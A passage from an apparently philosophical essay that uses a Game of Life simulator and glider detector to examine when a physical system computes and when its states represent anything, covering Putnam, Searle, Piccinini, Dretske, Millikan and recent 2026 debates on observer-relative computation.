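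*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a related measure against Putnam. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x|y) is the length when the program is also given y. If K(x|y) is far smaller than K(x), x is not independent of y. The paper counts only independent outputs towards a system's intelligence. Relabelling a wall's states creates no independent outputs, so the wall scores about zero. This protects the paper's measure of intelligence, but it cannot settle whether something runs Life, because the Simulator's successive grids are not independent either. Each follows from the one before by a short rule.

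On the *mechanistic account*, which Shagrir discusses in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, a system computes only if it has the teleological function of following a medium-independent rule, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A rule is medium-independent if it could also work in other materials. A watch on a rock has the function of telling the time, so it does not run Life. But suppose that Rendell's Turing machine appeared by chance in an enormous random Life grid. It would go through the same steps as the one he built, and the same changes would have the same effects, yet it would have no function. It seems wrong to deny that it computes. Having a function is also not enough without the right transitions, because a broken Simulator still has the function of running Life but does not run it.

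Finally, *Physical Computing* (2022) lists semantic limits alongside causal and counterfactual ones. A semantic limit allows a map only if the system's states represent something. Such a limit may help define computing, but using it here would be circular, because we are restricting the map to find out whether the Simulator's or the Detector's states represent anything.

*Computational Implementation* (2016) treats the physical realisation of a computation as a basic concept instead of defining it, on the grounds that cause, person and knowledge have also resisted definition. That may be right, but people still need some way to settle disagreements about particular machines.

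### How much triviality survives

Sprevak credits Chalmers with more progress on this problem than anyone else, but concludes that his account does not block the triviality arguments. Even if strong conditionals are required, every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and Sprevak thinks almost every physical system of interest has both. Specifying what physical kind of inputs and outputs a system must have limits the problem to systems that already behave correctly. But any such system may still count as having any inner workings, which matters a great deal in cognitive science, where researchers often agree about behaviour and disagree about the method that produces it.

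He also doubts that combinatorial-state automata can describe every kind of computer. A Turing machine keeps its control states separate from the data on its tape, and it has to pass over every square in between to reach a distant one. A single list of substates blurs the distinction between control and data, and it doesn't require the machine to read its items in order. Adding these features back would turn the general description into a description of Turing machines, and other designs would need different additions. This is a serious problem for a general theory of computing, but it matters less for Life, which is already defined by a list of cells and a local rule.

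One system can also run several automata at once. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even the stricter theories leave room for this weaker result. For example, if we read the Simulator's 0s as on and its 1s as off, it follows a different cellular automaton, in which an off cell turns on unless exactly five or six of its neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on unless exactly five are. This mapping is as short as the usual one and works just as well when someone changes a bit, and nothing inside the machine makes one reading right and the other wrong.

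This is much less damaging than Putnam's theorem. *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism* compares it with counting. A pack of cards is both one pack and fifty-two cards, but neither number is trivial, because there can be good reasons to count in one way. Chalmers likewise accepts that an observer may choose among the descriptions that fit a system, but holds that whether a description fits is objective. The reversed reading does affect content, however. Someone who proposes that a 1 represents an on cell needs a reason beyond the fact that the map works.

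### A check to use in practice

Even without a complete theory of computing, people can check a particular map in three steps.

One test requires the interpreter to **fix the map in advance**, by writing down which physical states stand for what before the system runs. This immediately rules out the plain rock. Its groups s₁ to s₇ consist of whatever states it happened to be in during each minute, so nobody can list them beforehand without predicting the exact condition of the whole rock.

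An interpretation can be tested on new cases, for example by choosing a starting grid with a coin toss for each cell and changing a few cells partway through the run. It is less clear how many cases are enough. Schweizer points out that no physical machine handles every case its abstract rule covers. A pocket calculator limited to six digits cannot add a million to a million, and he thinks only our purposes decide whether it still counts as adding. Some of the difficulty goes away if the claim includes its limits, such as that the calculator adds numbers of up to six digits, or that the Simulator runs Life on a 10-by-10 grid.

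**Compare the map with what it explains.** Kolmogorov complexity gives one comparison. For a starting grid G chosen by coin tosses, K(G) is about 100 bits. Given the Simulator's memory S and the map, K(G|S) is close to zero. Given an unmarked rock, it is still about 100 bits, so the rock has told us nothing about the grid. But the scratched rock does as well as the Simulator on this measure, even for later generations, because Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program and not how long it takes to run. The user's work has to count too:

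| System | What the map contains | Work to read generation 30 | Effect of changing one cell midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rock | a list of 100 bits per generation | find the answer in the list | there is no cell to change |
| Scratched rock with a watch | where the scratches are, and the Life rule | 3,000 cell updates | someone has to scratch a new grid and restart the watch |
| Recorded video | where each cell is on the screen | 100 lookups | the next frame stays the same |
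| Simulator | where each cell is in memory | 100 lookups | the next grid follows the Life rule |

Reading the scratched rock takes more work with each generation, whereas reading the Simulator always takes the same amount. If the user needs the Life rule to read the next grid, the system itself has not applied the rule.

The Detector's map, on which a flag of 1 means that there is a glider on the grid, is even shorter. New cases should include gliders in untried places, empty grids, and the glider with the sixth cell. Anyone allowed to revise the map afterwards can always switch to the reading on which the flag was right about that last case. Someone who wrote "there is a glider" beforehand has to accept that either the flag or their proposal was wrong.

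## Asking whether computation itself depends on an observer

The Simulator passes the checks that the plain rock fails, because it has a short map that keeps working when someone changes a bit. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture he reprinted almost unchanged in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle (1990) argues that even an ordinary computer computes only relative to the people who use it. If he is right, passing these checks is not enough, because the Simulator's 0s and 1s still come from us, and there is little point in asking what they represent apart from us.

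### Searle's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. To compute is, by definition, to manipulate symbols according to formal rules. Alan Turing's original machine, for example, rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. Searle calls this *syntax*, meaning the form of the symbols as opposed to their meaning.
2. Physics does not define symbols. Every written 0 is a physical thing, but no physical property makes something a 0 or makes two things the same symbol.
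3. A physical state is therefore a symbol only because somebody treats it as one.
4. So nobody can discover that an object computes by itself. People can only assign a computation to it.

Searle supports the second step by pointing to the range of materials that could make up a computer. A home computer contains states that people can use as 0s and 1s, but no actual 0s or 1s. He cites writers who accept that the same computation could run on water pipes, on an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese, or on trained pigeons. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made from.

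A common reply is that the symbols stop being mysterious once the steps are simple enough. The Simulator counts neighbours by adding bits, it adds bits with logic gates, and each gate only switches between two voltages. Nothing in the machine has to understand any of this. Searle answers that breaking a complicated operation into simple ones doesn't explain what makes a voltage a 1. The user settles that for a commercial computer, but a brain has no user, so he concludes that "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense and is not even false.

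He makes one exception. A person who does long division by consciously following the rules really is following them, whatever anyone else thinks.

### The wall that runs a word processor

The lecture's best-known example is the wall behind Searle's back. It contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same formal structure as the word processor WordStar. The textbook definition therefore implies that the wall is running WordStar, and that a big enough wall is running every program.

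Searle's wall argument resembles Putnam's theorem about the rock but is less formal, and similar replies work against it. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, objects that Searle considers a slice of the wall's history in isolation, when he should look for parts that tend to act on one another. Endicott also reports a referee's suggestion that the wall may have the *capacity* to implement many programs, because its states match their structure, without actually implementing them. On this view, a system implements a program only if a physical store of that program interacts with the device in the right way. The Simulator has such a store in its memory, but the wall has nothing like it.

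Excluding the wall does not answer Searle, though. He says himself that a tighter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among the program's states, would probably exclude the wall but would not help. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, therefore treats Searle's lecture as containing two arguments, one that everything computes and another, which does not rely on the first, that nothing computes by itself.

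Even if exactly one map fitted the Simulator, Searle thinks it would establish only what people could use the machine for, and that using it is a further step. He compares computers with chairs. An explorer might find a rock of the right shape to sit on, but the rock does not function as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, he allows that researchers might find a pattern of events in his brain that matches a text editor running on his computer, but he thinks the pattern would become a computation only when somebody interpreted it as one. So Searle can agree when Chalmers shows that few maps satisfy his strong conditionals. Some objects suit computational use much better than others, which is why people build computers instead of trying to compute with walls.

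### How this differs from the Chinese room

Searle is better known for an argument from 1980. He imagines himself in a room, following a program that handles Chinese symbols. His replies are good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding, because he has everything the program could give a computer. Some critics suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. He replied that the camera would only bring in more symbols, and the person handling them would understand no more than before.

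In the Chinese room argument, Searle takes for granted that the person really is manipulating symbols by running a program, and denies only that this suffices for meaning. He drops that assumption in his 1990 argument, and says he should have noticed the problem ten years earlier. Preston explains that the first argument is meant to show that computation is not sufficient for thought, and that the second, if it works, shows that it is not necessary either.

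The two arguments also target different claims about the Detector. The Chinese room is an argument against the claim that the Detector's flag means "there is a glider" simply because the program handles the flag according to certain rules. The later argument is against the assumption that the flag is a 1 at all.

### What "intrinsic" could mean

Searle often states his conclusion by saying that syntax is not "intrinsic" to physics. Endicott complains that Searle uses the word in at least three senses. A feature may be intrinsic because:

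- physical facts determine whether a thing has it;
- physical terms are enough to define it;
- it is real, as opposed to derived, observer-relative or merely "as if".

The argument needs a further premise to get from its second step, which is about definition, to its conclusion about reality, because a feature can be real without having a definition in physics. Searle's own example is the heart. He says that it is an actual fact that hearts pump blood and that nobody assigned the word "pump" to them by convention. Yet "pump" isn't a term of physics, and pumps can be made of muscle, steel or plastic. Preston similarly says that the functions of organs are no less intrinsic to them for being biological.

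Searle could reply that a pump, like a carburettor, has to produce a physical effect. This is a good reply, but it makes his argument depend on whether computing could also be defined by its effects.

Preston agrees with Searle that computing is not intrinsic to the machine, because in physics, chemistry and biology no property of a system depends on someone having labelled its states. But he dislikes the term "observer-relative", because nobody turns a machine into a computer by looking at it. In his view, being a computer depends on designers having at some point assigned 0 and 1 to two kinds of electronic state. Whether they did so is a historical fact, so whether an object is a computer has an objective answer, just as a banknote is currency because a central bank once gave it that status. The assignment is arbitrary only in that the designers could just as well have chosen a different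 one, though they could not have chosen just any circuit.

This raises a problem for the Turing machine that appears by chance in an enormous random Life grid. No designer assigned anything to its patterns, so on Preston's view it is not a computer in the present sense of the word. He does not object to extending the word to such cases, as long as people do not present the extension as a discovery. But the chance machine would behave exactly as Rendell's does. The history of design gives Rendell's machine labels that the chance machine lacks, and it is hard to see what else that history adds.

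### Defining computation by what the parts do

In his *mechanistic account*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini tries to define computing by effects. Dewhurst defends the account in *Rejecting the Received View* against the common opinion that nothing can compute unless its states represent something. In this account, a computation consists of *processors* manipulating strings of *digits*. Two physical states are digits of the same type if any given type of processor manipulates them in the same way. Processors, in turn, are classified by what they do to digits.

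Suppose the Simulator uses about 5 volts for a 1 and about 0 volts for a 0. A memory location at 4.9 volts and another at 5.1 volts have the same effect on the circuit that adds up neighbours, so both hold the same digit, whether or not anyone says what the digit means. Dewhurst says that the voltage is an instance of the digit rather than a representation of it, much as a particular brass device is an instance of a carburettor.

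Sprevak had put an awkward case to accounts of this kind. A logic gate has two inputs and one output, and behaves like this:

| Inputs | Output | Reading with 5 V as "true" | Reading with 0 V as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both at 0 V | 0 V | two falses give false | two trues give true |
| one at 0 V and one at 5 V | 0 V | a true and a false give false | a true and a false give true |
| both at 5 V | 5 V | two trues give true | two falses give false |

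An electronic gate might output 5 volts when both its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts counts as "true", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. The same gate computes OR if 0 volts counts as "true", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Sprevak concludes that we have to say what the voltages represent before we can say what the gate computes.

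Dewhurst accepts that nothing in the gate makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but he denies that this matters. In his view, the first two columns already describe the whole computation, and people add the names "AND" and "OR". Similarly, he thinks that the chess computer and stock-market predictor in another of Sprevak's examples, which process their digits identically, perform the same computation and differ only in what people use them for. Dewhurst does think that what a computer's states represent depends on an outside observer, and he illustrates this with the vending machine that went to Panama. He therefore agrees with much of Searle's view of what a computer's states mean, but rejects the claim that its digits exist only for an observer.

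A drawback of Dewhurst's view is that many familiar names for computations, including "Life", turn out to be labels. Reading the Simulator's 0s as on and its 1s as off gives a different cellular automaton, which Dewhurst would have to count as the same computation as Life. This seems right, though it sounds odd, because we can state what the two readings have in common without using "on" or "off". A memory location goes to the high voltage if exactly three of its neighbours are high, or if it is already high and exactly two of its neighbours are. Otherwise it goes to the low voltage. An engineer could discover this rule with a voltmeter, without knowing what the machine was for.

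### The mapmaker

Searle's argument returned in 2026 in a debate about whether computers could be conscious. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation needs a *mapmaker*, a living agent with experiences who decides which physical states stand for which concepts. He distinguishes *discretization* from *alphabetization*, which engineers tend to conflate. In his account, discretization is a physical process that needs no mapmaker, as when a transistor settles at a stable 5 volts. Alphabetization assigns such stable states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and he says only a mapmaker can do this.

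Lerchner directs this against Piccinini in particular. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but the computational description omits it because the mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner also imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the melody played backwards, and a third as a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading over the others.

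Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept the melody example completely. Symbols that people assign are observer-relative. But they think that Lerchner has treated three different kinds of choice as one:

- **Labels.** Someone calls a voltage "1", or a note, or a price. Changing the label changes no prediction about the device, so a label cannot be wrong about it.
- **Boundaries and variables.** Researchers decide what belongs to the system, what to measure and which changes to try. These choices can be wrong, because they can lead to predictions that fail.
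- **Grain.** This is how finely the description divides the system's states. Once the boundary and variables are in place, Ma and Kanai hold that the system's own responses to interventions determine the grain. One way to find it is to look for the *effective information*, a measure of how well setting the present state distinguishes between the states that could follow.

The small rise in voltage concerns how finely to distinguish the machine's states. If an engineer raises one of the Simulator's memory locations from 4.9 to 5.0 volts, the next grid stays the same, whereas raising it from 0 to 5 volts can change up to nine cells. Someone who drew the line between the two digits at 4.95 volts would treat 4.9 volts as a low voltage, predict the wrong grid and discover the mistake by running the machine. Real circuits also respond unreliably in an intermediate range of voltages, and an engineer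 has some freedom about where in that range to draw the line. But the exact line makes hardly any difference, because a working machine's voltages pass through the range quickly as they move between stable values.

A person can thus choose a description without creating what it describes. Ma and Kanai point out that a heart is a pump, a gland and an electrical oscillator. Cardiologists choose among these descriptions depending on what they want to know, but the heart does all three things whichever they choose. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the grain is independent of observers only once somebody has made a sensible choice of boundary and variables, and that different measures may give different grains for the same system. They have not shown that every system has a single correct computational description. This does not seem to matter much for the Simulator, since descriptions of its voltages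 and of its gliders can both be true.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner. They grant that voltages constrain other voltages whether or not anyone is watching. But they object that machines of different construction can share "the same organisation" only by belonging to an abstract class, and somebody has to decide what belongs to that class. Piccinini's constraints make the class smaller, but on their view somebody must still decide what belongs to it.

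This objection applies to far too much, including metabolism, on which Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends. Metabolism is also an abstract class, covering processes in both bacteria and whales. People chose the word and decided how widely to apply it, but bacteria were metabolising long before people existed. If belonging to such a class made a process observer-relative, the objection would count against Bishop and Nasuto's theory of consciousness as much as against Piccinini's theory of computation.

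Their examples are more persuasive. One is a chess program that controls a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation, with each lamp's colour depending on the piece on one square of the board. The program is unchanged, but whether it is playing chess depends on what people are doing with it. Another comes from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who described programs that treated the contents of memory as screen coordinates and unexpectedly drew regular figures, some with circles in them, although nothing in the design had to do with circles. These examples are good reasons to think that what a computation is *for*, or *about*, depends on people. Dewhurst would agree, and add that the processing of digits is the same in the lamps as in the chess game.

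Bishop and Nasuto also discuss the gate that computes either AND or OR. They admit in a footnote that the number of consistent readings shrinks as a circuit grows more complex, but maintain that every reading depends on which voltage counts as true. In the Simulator, that leaves the choice of whether to call a high voltage "on" or "off". This is a choice of label, and Ma and Kanai conceded at the start that labels depend on the observer.

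None of this settles whether a computer could be conscious. Lerchner reasons that computation needs a conscious mapmaker, so computation cannot be what produces consciousness. But even if the labels need a conscious person, the labeled system could still be conscious, as brains are when neuroscientists label their states. Lerchner also needs the premise that consciousness depends on a system's physical constitution and could not arise from the way its parts affect one another, and Bishop and Nasuto need their claim about metabolism. Ma and Kanai do not show that any machine is conscious. A small network that settles into stored patterns meets both of their criteria for observer-independent computation, but they do not consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

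### The Simulator with nobody to read it

Suppose the Simulator keeps running after its screen breaks, its manual is lost and everyone who could have worked out what it does has died. Its memory still holds high and low voltages, and they still change according to the rule about two or three high neighbours.

The word "neighbour" still applies inside the machine, even if the memory stores the grid as one long row with a cell's neighbours scattered along it. Changing one cell can affect only nine cells in the next generation, itself and eight others, and those eight are its neighbours. Straight and diagonal neighbours also remain distinct, because on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges join, two cells that share a side have four neighbours in common, while two that touch only at a corner have two. So the machine still contains a glider, as a travelling pattern of five high voltages.

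The glider is no longer moving *down and to the right*, however. If someone turned the whole grid round or reflected it, every cell would affect the same cells as before, so the directions came only from the layout of the screen. What happens to facts of this kind also depends on whether the designers' past decisions still count:

| Fact about the Simulator | If nobody can read it | If nobody designed it either |
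|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 volts have the same effect on the adding circuit | remains | remains |
| Changing one cell can affect nine cells in the next generation | remains | remains |
| Five high voltages reappear one diagonal step away after four generations | remains | remains |
| A high voltage means "on" | remains if a past assignment is enough, as Preston thinks | lost |
| The glider is moving down and to the right | remains if the designers' layout still counts | lost |
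| A bit flipped by stray radiation is an error | remains if the designers' intention still counts | lost, unless something else sets a standard |

Searle can accept all the facts about voltages and their effects. He would refuse to call them a computation, and to that extent the disagreement is about a word. But he also claims that such a pattern does not explain how a system works. His example is a word processor, which simulates a typewriter very well, although nobody thinks typewriters work by running word-processing software.

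He is right about typewriters, because a typewriter produces the same letters as the software but works differently inside. The claim that the Simulator follows the Life rule is a claim about its internal workings, and an engineer can test it by changing them. The rule explains, for example, why raising the voltage for the sixth cell turns the glider into a U. This explanation would be just as good if the Simulator had come together by accident.

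The flipped bit is a harder case. When radiation turns a low voltage high, the circuits process the new value as they would any other, and nothing in the voltages marks it as a mistake. If the designers' intentions count, the bit is wrong because they wanted it to be low. Anyone who sets those intentions aside needs another standard for calling it wrong, perhaps how the system uses the bit or what it was selected to do.

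## Telling a state that represents from one that only carries information

A flipped bit is an error only if the bit is supposed to represent something. On the simplest account, a state represents whatever it correlates with, regardless of its designers or users. Correlations are easy to measure and don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are so common that, on this account, nearly everything represents nearly everything around it.

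### Mutual information

The usual measure of correlation is the mutual information that Flint tried to use with his groupings of states. For two variables X and Y, it is:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of the two variables, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X and Y are independent, H(X,Y) equals H(X) + H(Y), and the mutual information is zero. If Y determines X, the mutual information equals H(X). The calculation needs probabilities, so it applies to a set-up that someone could repeat many times, not to a single snapshot.

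Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, rejects mutual information as a way to tell whether knowledge is building up in one part of a physical system. He imagines a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and stores its position. If the object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, the computer's memory ends up sharing three bits of mutual information with the object's position. But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's casing, where each photon may disturb an electron or a chemical bond. Someone who could read all these tiny changes could work out the object's position, so the casing also has three bits of mutual information with it.

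People can read the bits in memory with ordinary precision, but not the faint traces in the casing. This explains why they would consult the memory, but mutual information does not measure how easy information is to get at.

The Detector shows what else the measure leaves out. Suppose it now watches a Life grid on another machine through an unreliable connection that sometimes garbles the cells. A glider occurs in 1% of frames. The flag goes up in 95% of the frames that contain a glider and in 2% of those that do not. In 10,000 frames, that gives:

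| | Flag up | Flag down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No glider | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 raised flags, or 32%, are on frames that contain a glider. Gliders are so rare that even a 2% false alarm rate produces twice as many false alarms as detections. Yet the flag has a good deal of mutual information with gliders. It removes 0.048 of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether a frame contains one, or nearly 60%.

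The cells on the other machine score higher, because they determine whether there is a glider and so carry all 0.081 bits. Processing a signal cannot add to the information it carries about its source, so by this measure nothing represents a glider better than the glider itself. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so the glider would represent the flag.

Mutual information also doesn't distinguish correct signals from mistaken ones. If someone swapped the flag's two values, so that it went down for a match and up otherwise, the mutual information would still be 0.048 bits, but the Detector would halt the run in nearly all the wrong frames. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a human example. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of things, although their visual system carries as much information about where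 those things are as before.

### Readers and uses

Perhaps a state represents something only if its information is in a form that some reader can use. The signals leaving a person's retina contain the information that a cat is in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists often count information as usable if a *linear decoder*, which only adds up weighted signals, can read it. They point out that choosing a decoder means assuming something about what the rest of the system can do.

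Flint shows why we need to limit which readers count. A chemistry textbook cannot predict anything by itself, so we might say that knowledge consists of a book together with a reader that uses it to make predictions. But a superintelligence might be able to work out chemistry from an ordinary rock, so if every possible reader counts, the rock holds as much knowledge as the textbook. The rock with a watch strapped to it had the same problem, since its reader had to run Life.

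The obvious remedy is to count only the readers a system actually has. Flint worries that this would leave no objective difference between a careful history of a battle and a made-up one. The remedy causes little difficulty for the Detector, because its reader is the halting routine, and anyone can examine the program to see what that routine can do with a flag.

A stricter requirement is that the system must use the state, which researchers can test by intervention. Activity in the brain's fusiform face area correlates with seeing faces. The evidence that the brain uses this activity is that electrical stimulation there makes people see something like a face, and damage there makes them worse at recognising faces. The matching test for the Detector is to set the flag to 1 while the grid is empty and see whether the run halts.

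Flint also rejects defining knowledge by its use. A ship's crew may draw an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship may then sink before anyone uses the map, but it seems wrong to say that no knowledge accumulated as they drew it. His practical reason is that if a robot vacuum cleaner had built a model of human psychology, he would want to know before it acted on the model.

Being used is also not enough to make a state a representation. The Simulator uses all its bits to calculate the next grid, but this shows only that they affect later bits, not that they stand for anything. The lost map has a purpose, which the bits may lack. The crew drew it to guide sailors, and a reef in the wrong place would be a mistake even if nobody ever saw the map. Several philosophers have tried to explain representation in terms of purposes, or *functions*, including functions that nobody intended.

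### Information that cannot be false

One of them was Fred Dretske, who began with a stricter notion of information. Mutual information is an average over all the signals that might arrive. It says how much information there is but not what the information is. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the content of a single signal instead. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if two conditions hold:

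- given *r* and what the receiver already knows, the probability that *s* is F is exactly 1;
- given only what the receiver already knows, it is less than 1.

A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is some petrol left only if its reading guarantees that there is.

He gives three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if 90% were enough, a signal could make each of two facts 91% likely, and so carry both pieces of information, but not the information that both facts hold, because together they might be less than 90% likely. Second, information could be lost in copying even though every link met the standard. If a message is 91% reliable about a second message, which is 91% reliable about an event, the first may be only about 83% reliable about the event. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red,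 so it would be odd to say that they have the information that it is.

By this definition, a raised flag does not carry the information that there is a glider, because the probability of a glider given a raised flag is only 0.32. This holds even in the 95 frames where there is one. Cutting false alarms from 2% of empty frames to one in 100,000 would not be enough, because there would still be a glider only 99.9% of the times the flag was raised. If the program works, a raised flag does guarantee that the copy of the frame that reached the Detector contains a match.

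Dretske allows people to ignore some possible failures. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but engineers treat its stiffness as fixed when they read the needle. He calls such background facts *channel conditions*. The flag's false alarms can't be ignored in this way, because they are part of its normal operation.

This definition also rules out false information, so a state that only carries information can't misrepresent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a closely related difficulty the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a brain state that dogs usually cause but a horse may also cause in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and is no longer mistaken when a horse causes it. The flag would likewise mean "a glider or a badly garbled frame",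 and would be right all 293 times.

### A function of carrying information

Dretske explains misrepresentation by saying that a state can have the job of carrying some information and fail to do it. In his example, blue ink on a map means that there is water in a certain place even if there is none, because the ink's job is to carry that information. People assign the ink its job, but he thinks that brain states acquire similar jobs through learning. A child who learns to recognise birds develops a state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same state occurs and misrepresents the aeroplane.

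A programmer could give the flag such a job, as a mapmaker gives one to the ink. But suppose an automated search produced the Detector by trying millions of programs and keeping the one that did best, and one bit in it behaves like the flag. Evolution and learning are closer to this case. If the search used the same unreliable frames, a raised flag never carried the information that there was a glider, so the search can't have kept it for carrying that information. A defender could reply only if the search had used clean frames in which every match was a glider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) names Dretske's strict definition as one source of the objections to his theory.

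He worried more that a state's function may not settle what it represents. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lure them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets then seem to misrepresent where the safe mud is. But perhaps their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they made no mistake. Whenever they indicated the mud, they did so by indicating the field, so evolution selected them for both. The flag raises the same question, since it can indicate a glider on the other machine only by indicating a match in the copy.

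Dretske answered that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. No fixed list of nearby signals could then be the content instead. Critics dispute whether this works. The condition also implies that innate perception can't misrepresent, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. The Detector would fail the condition because it can't learn a second way of detecting gliders.

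### What the consumer needs

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains what a signal represents by looking at how it is used. In her theory, every representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and evolution, learning or something similar has shaped the two to work together. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive. The splash represents danger nearby because danger had to be present on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive. When there was no danger, diving wasted energy, so a splash without danger is false.

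As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a signal need not be reliable. It only has to be right often enough for its consumers to benefit. Suppose that the automated search keeps programs that protect some data stored on the other machine's grid. Each glider that arrives unnoticed destroys data worth 100 units, while each halt costs one unit, whether or not there is a glider. Over 10,000 frames, the losses are:

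- without a Detector, 100 gliders destroy 10,000 units;
- with the Detector, five missed gliders destroy 500 units and 293 halts cost another 293, making 793.

The search will keep this program even though the flag is usually wrong. Halting helped in the 95 frames where there was a glider and wasted a unit in each of the other 198. On a functional theory, the flag can therefore mean "there is a glider" even though it is false about two-thirds of the time.

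If gliders became more common and occurred in half of all frames, the same Detector would be right 98% of the time. On Millikan's theory, the flag would mean what it did before but be true more often. That also seems right, because neither the program nor the purpose of halting would have changed.

The theory's main difficulty is that it can assign surprising contents. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. Snapping helped their ancestors only when the thing was food, so Millikan concludes that the frog's visual state represents food. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a more extreme case, in which a mutation makes some of the colour-blind *kimu* respond to red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at something red, which happens to keep them away from the *snorf*, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in them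 represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could hardly think of food.

Critics add that Millikan's theory gives states absurdly specific contents. Snapping did not help a frog if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so they argue that the frog's state should mean "healthy food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that a state can have that content only if its producer is sensitive to signals that carry information about infections and crows, and the frog's eyes receive no such signals. This reply depends on how loosely she uses "information", because if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving thing is fairly good evidence of healthy food as well as of food.

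Karen Neander's theory returns to the system that produces the state. In her view, a sensory state represents whatever evolution selected the system to respond to by producing that state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nourishment, so the content of its state is roughly "something small, dark and moving". The system also responds to the light reflected by the fly-sized thing, but only as a means of responding to the thing itself, so under a second clause of the theory the state represents the thing rather than the light.

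The two theories disagree about the glider with a sixth cell. Halting helped because a glider was on its way, so on Millikan's theory the flag is false when the pattern is about to become a U of seven cells. On Neander's theory the flag is true, because the program compares nine cells with a stored shape at a single moment and is not sensitive to whether the shape will travel.

### The coin machine again

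Dennett's example of a vending machine moved to Panama suggests that function can settle such questions. He calls the machine a *two-bitser*, after the slang for a quarter.

Dennett argues that when the content of the machine's state changes from quarters to balboas depends on why the machine is there. If the local soft-drink company chose it because it accepts balboas, then it correctly detects the first balboa, even if its counter still shows over 1.4 million American coins. If it was shipped by mistake, its first response to a balboa means nothing, and it starts to detect balboas only once somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work. The machine's parts and its record of past coins therefore aren't enough to determine the content.

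A harder question arises even if the machine never leaves America. It responds to a coin's weight, thickness, diameter and material, so why not say that it detects discs of a certain kind, and that it makes no mistake when it accepts a good slug? Dennett thinks that only the intentions of its makers and owners, who wanted it to detect quarters, rule this out. No one had such intentions for the frog, and Fodor argued that if all the flies in a pond were small, dark and moving, and nothing else was, then evolution selected frogs as much for catching small, dark, moving things as for catching flies.

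Dennett accepts that there may be no single right answer about what the frog's state represents, and says the same about people's thoughts. Fodor, Dretske and Searle replied that a human thought has a definite content, whatever purposes anyone reads into it. Millikan and Neander each use a principle to assign the frog's state a single content, but they arrive at different contents.

Function at least rules out some contents. Halting on garbled frames never protected any data, so the flag does not mean "a glider or a garbled frame". That solves the disjunction problem for the Detector. But the flag could still mean either "there is a glider" or "five cells in this arrangement are on", and choosing between them requires saying what counts as success for the halting routine.

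### A Detector with no history

If functions come from the past, two physically identical machines with different histories can represent different things. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment makes this hard to accept. Particles in a swamp collide by accident and form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy talks as he does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a historical theory none of his states has a function, and he has no beliefs.

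Millikan and Neander reply that this is surprising but true. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, although there could be no such thing. Being a representation may depend on history, as being somebody's child does. David Papineau answers instead that his theory is about what representations are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter whether a merely possible Swampman has thoughts. Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't both reduce representation to selection and allow representation without selection.

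Others give up the historical theory of function. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to its owner's fitness. Swampman's eyes then have functions from the start, but other philosophers have heavily criticised this account.

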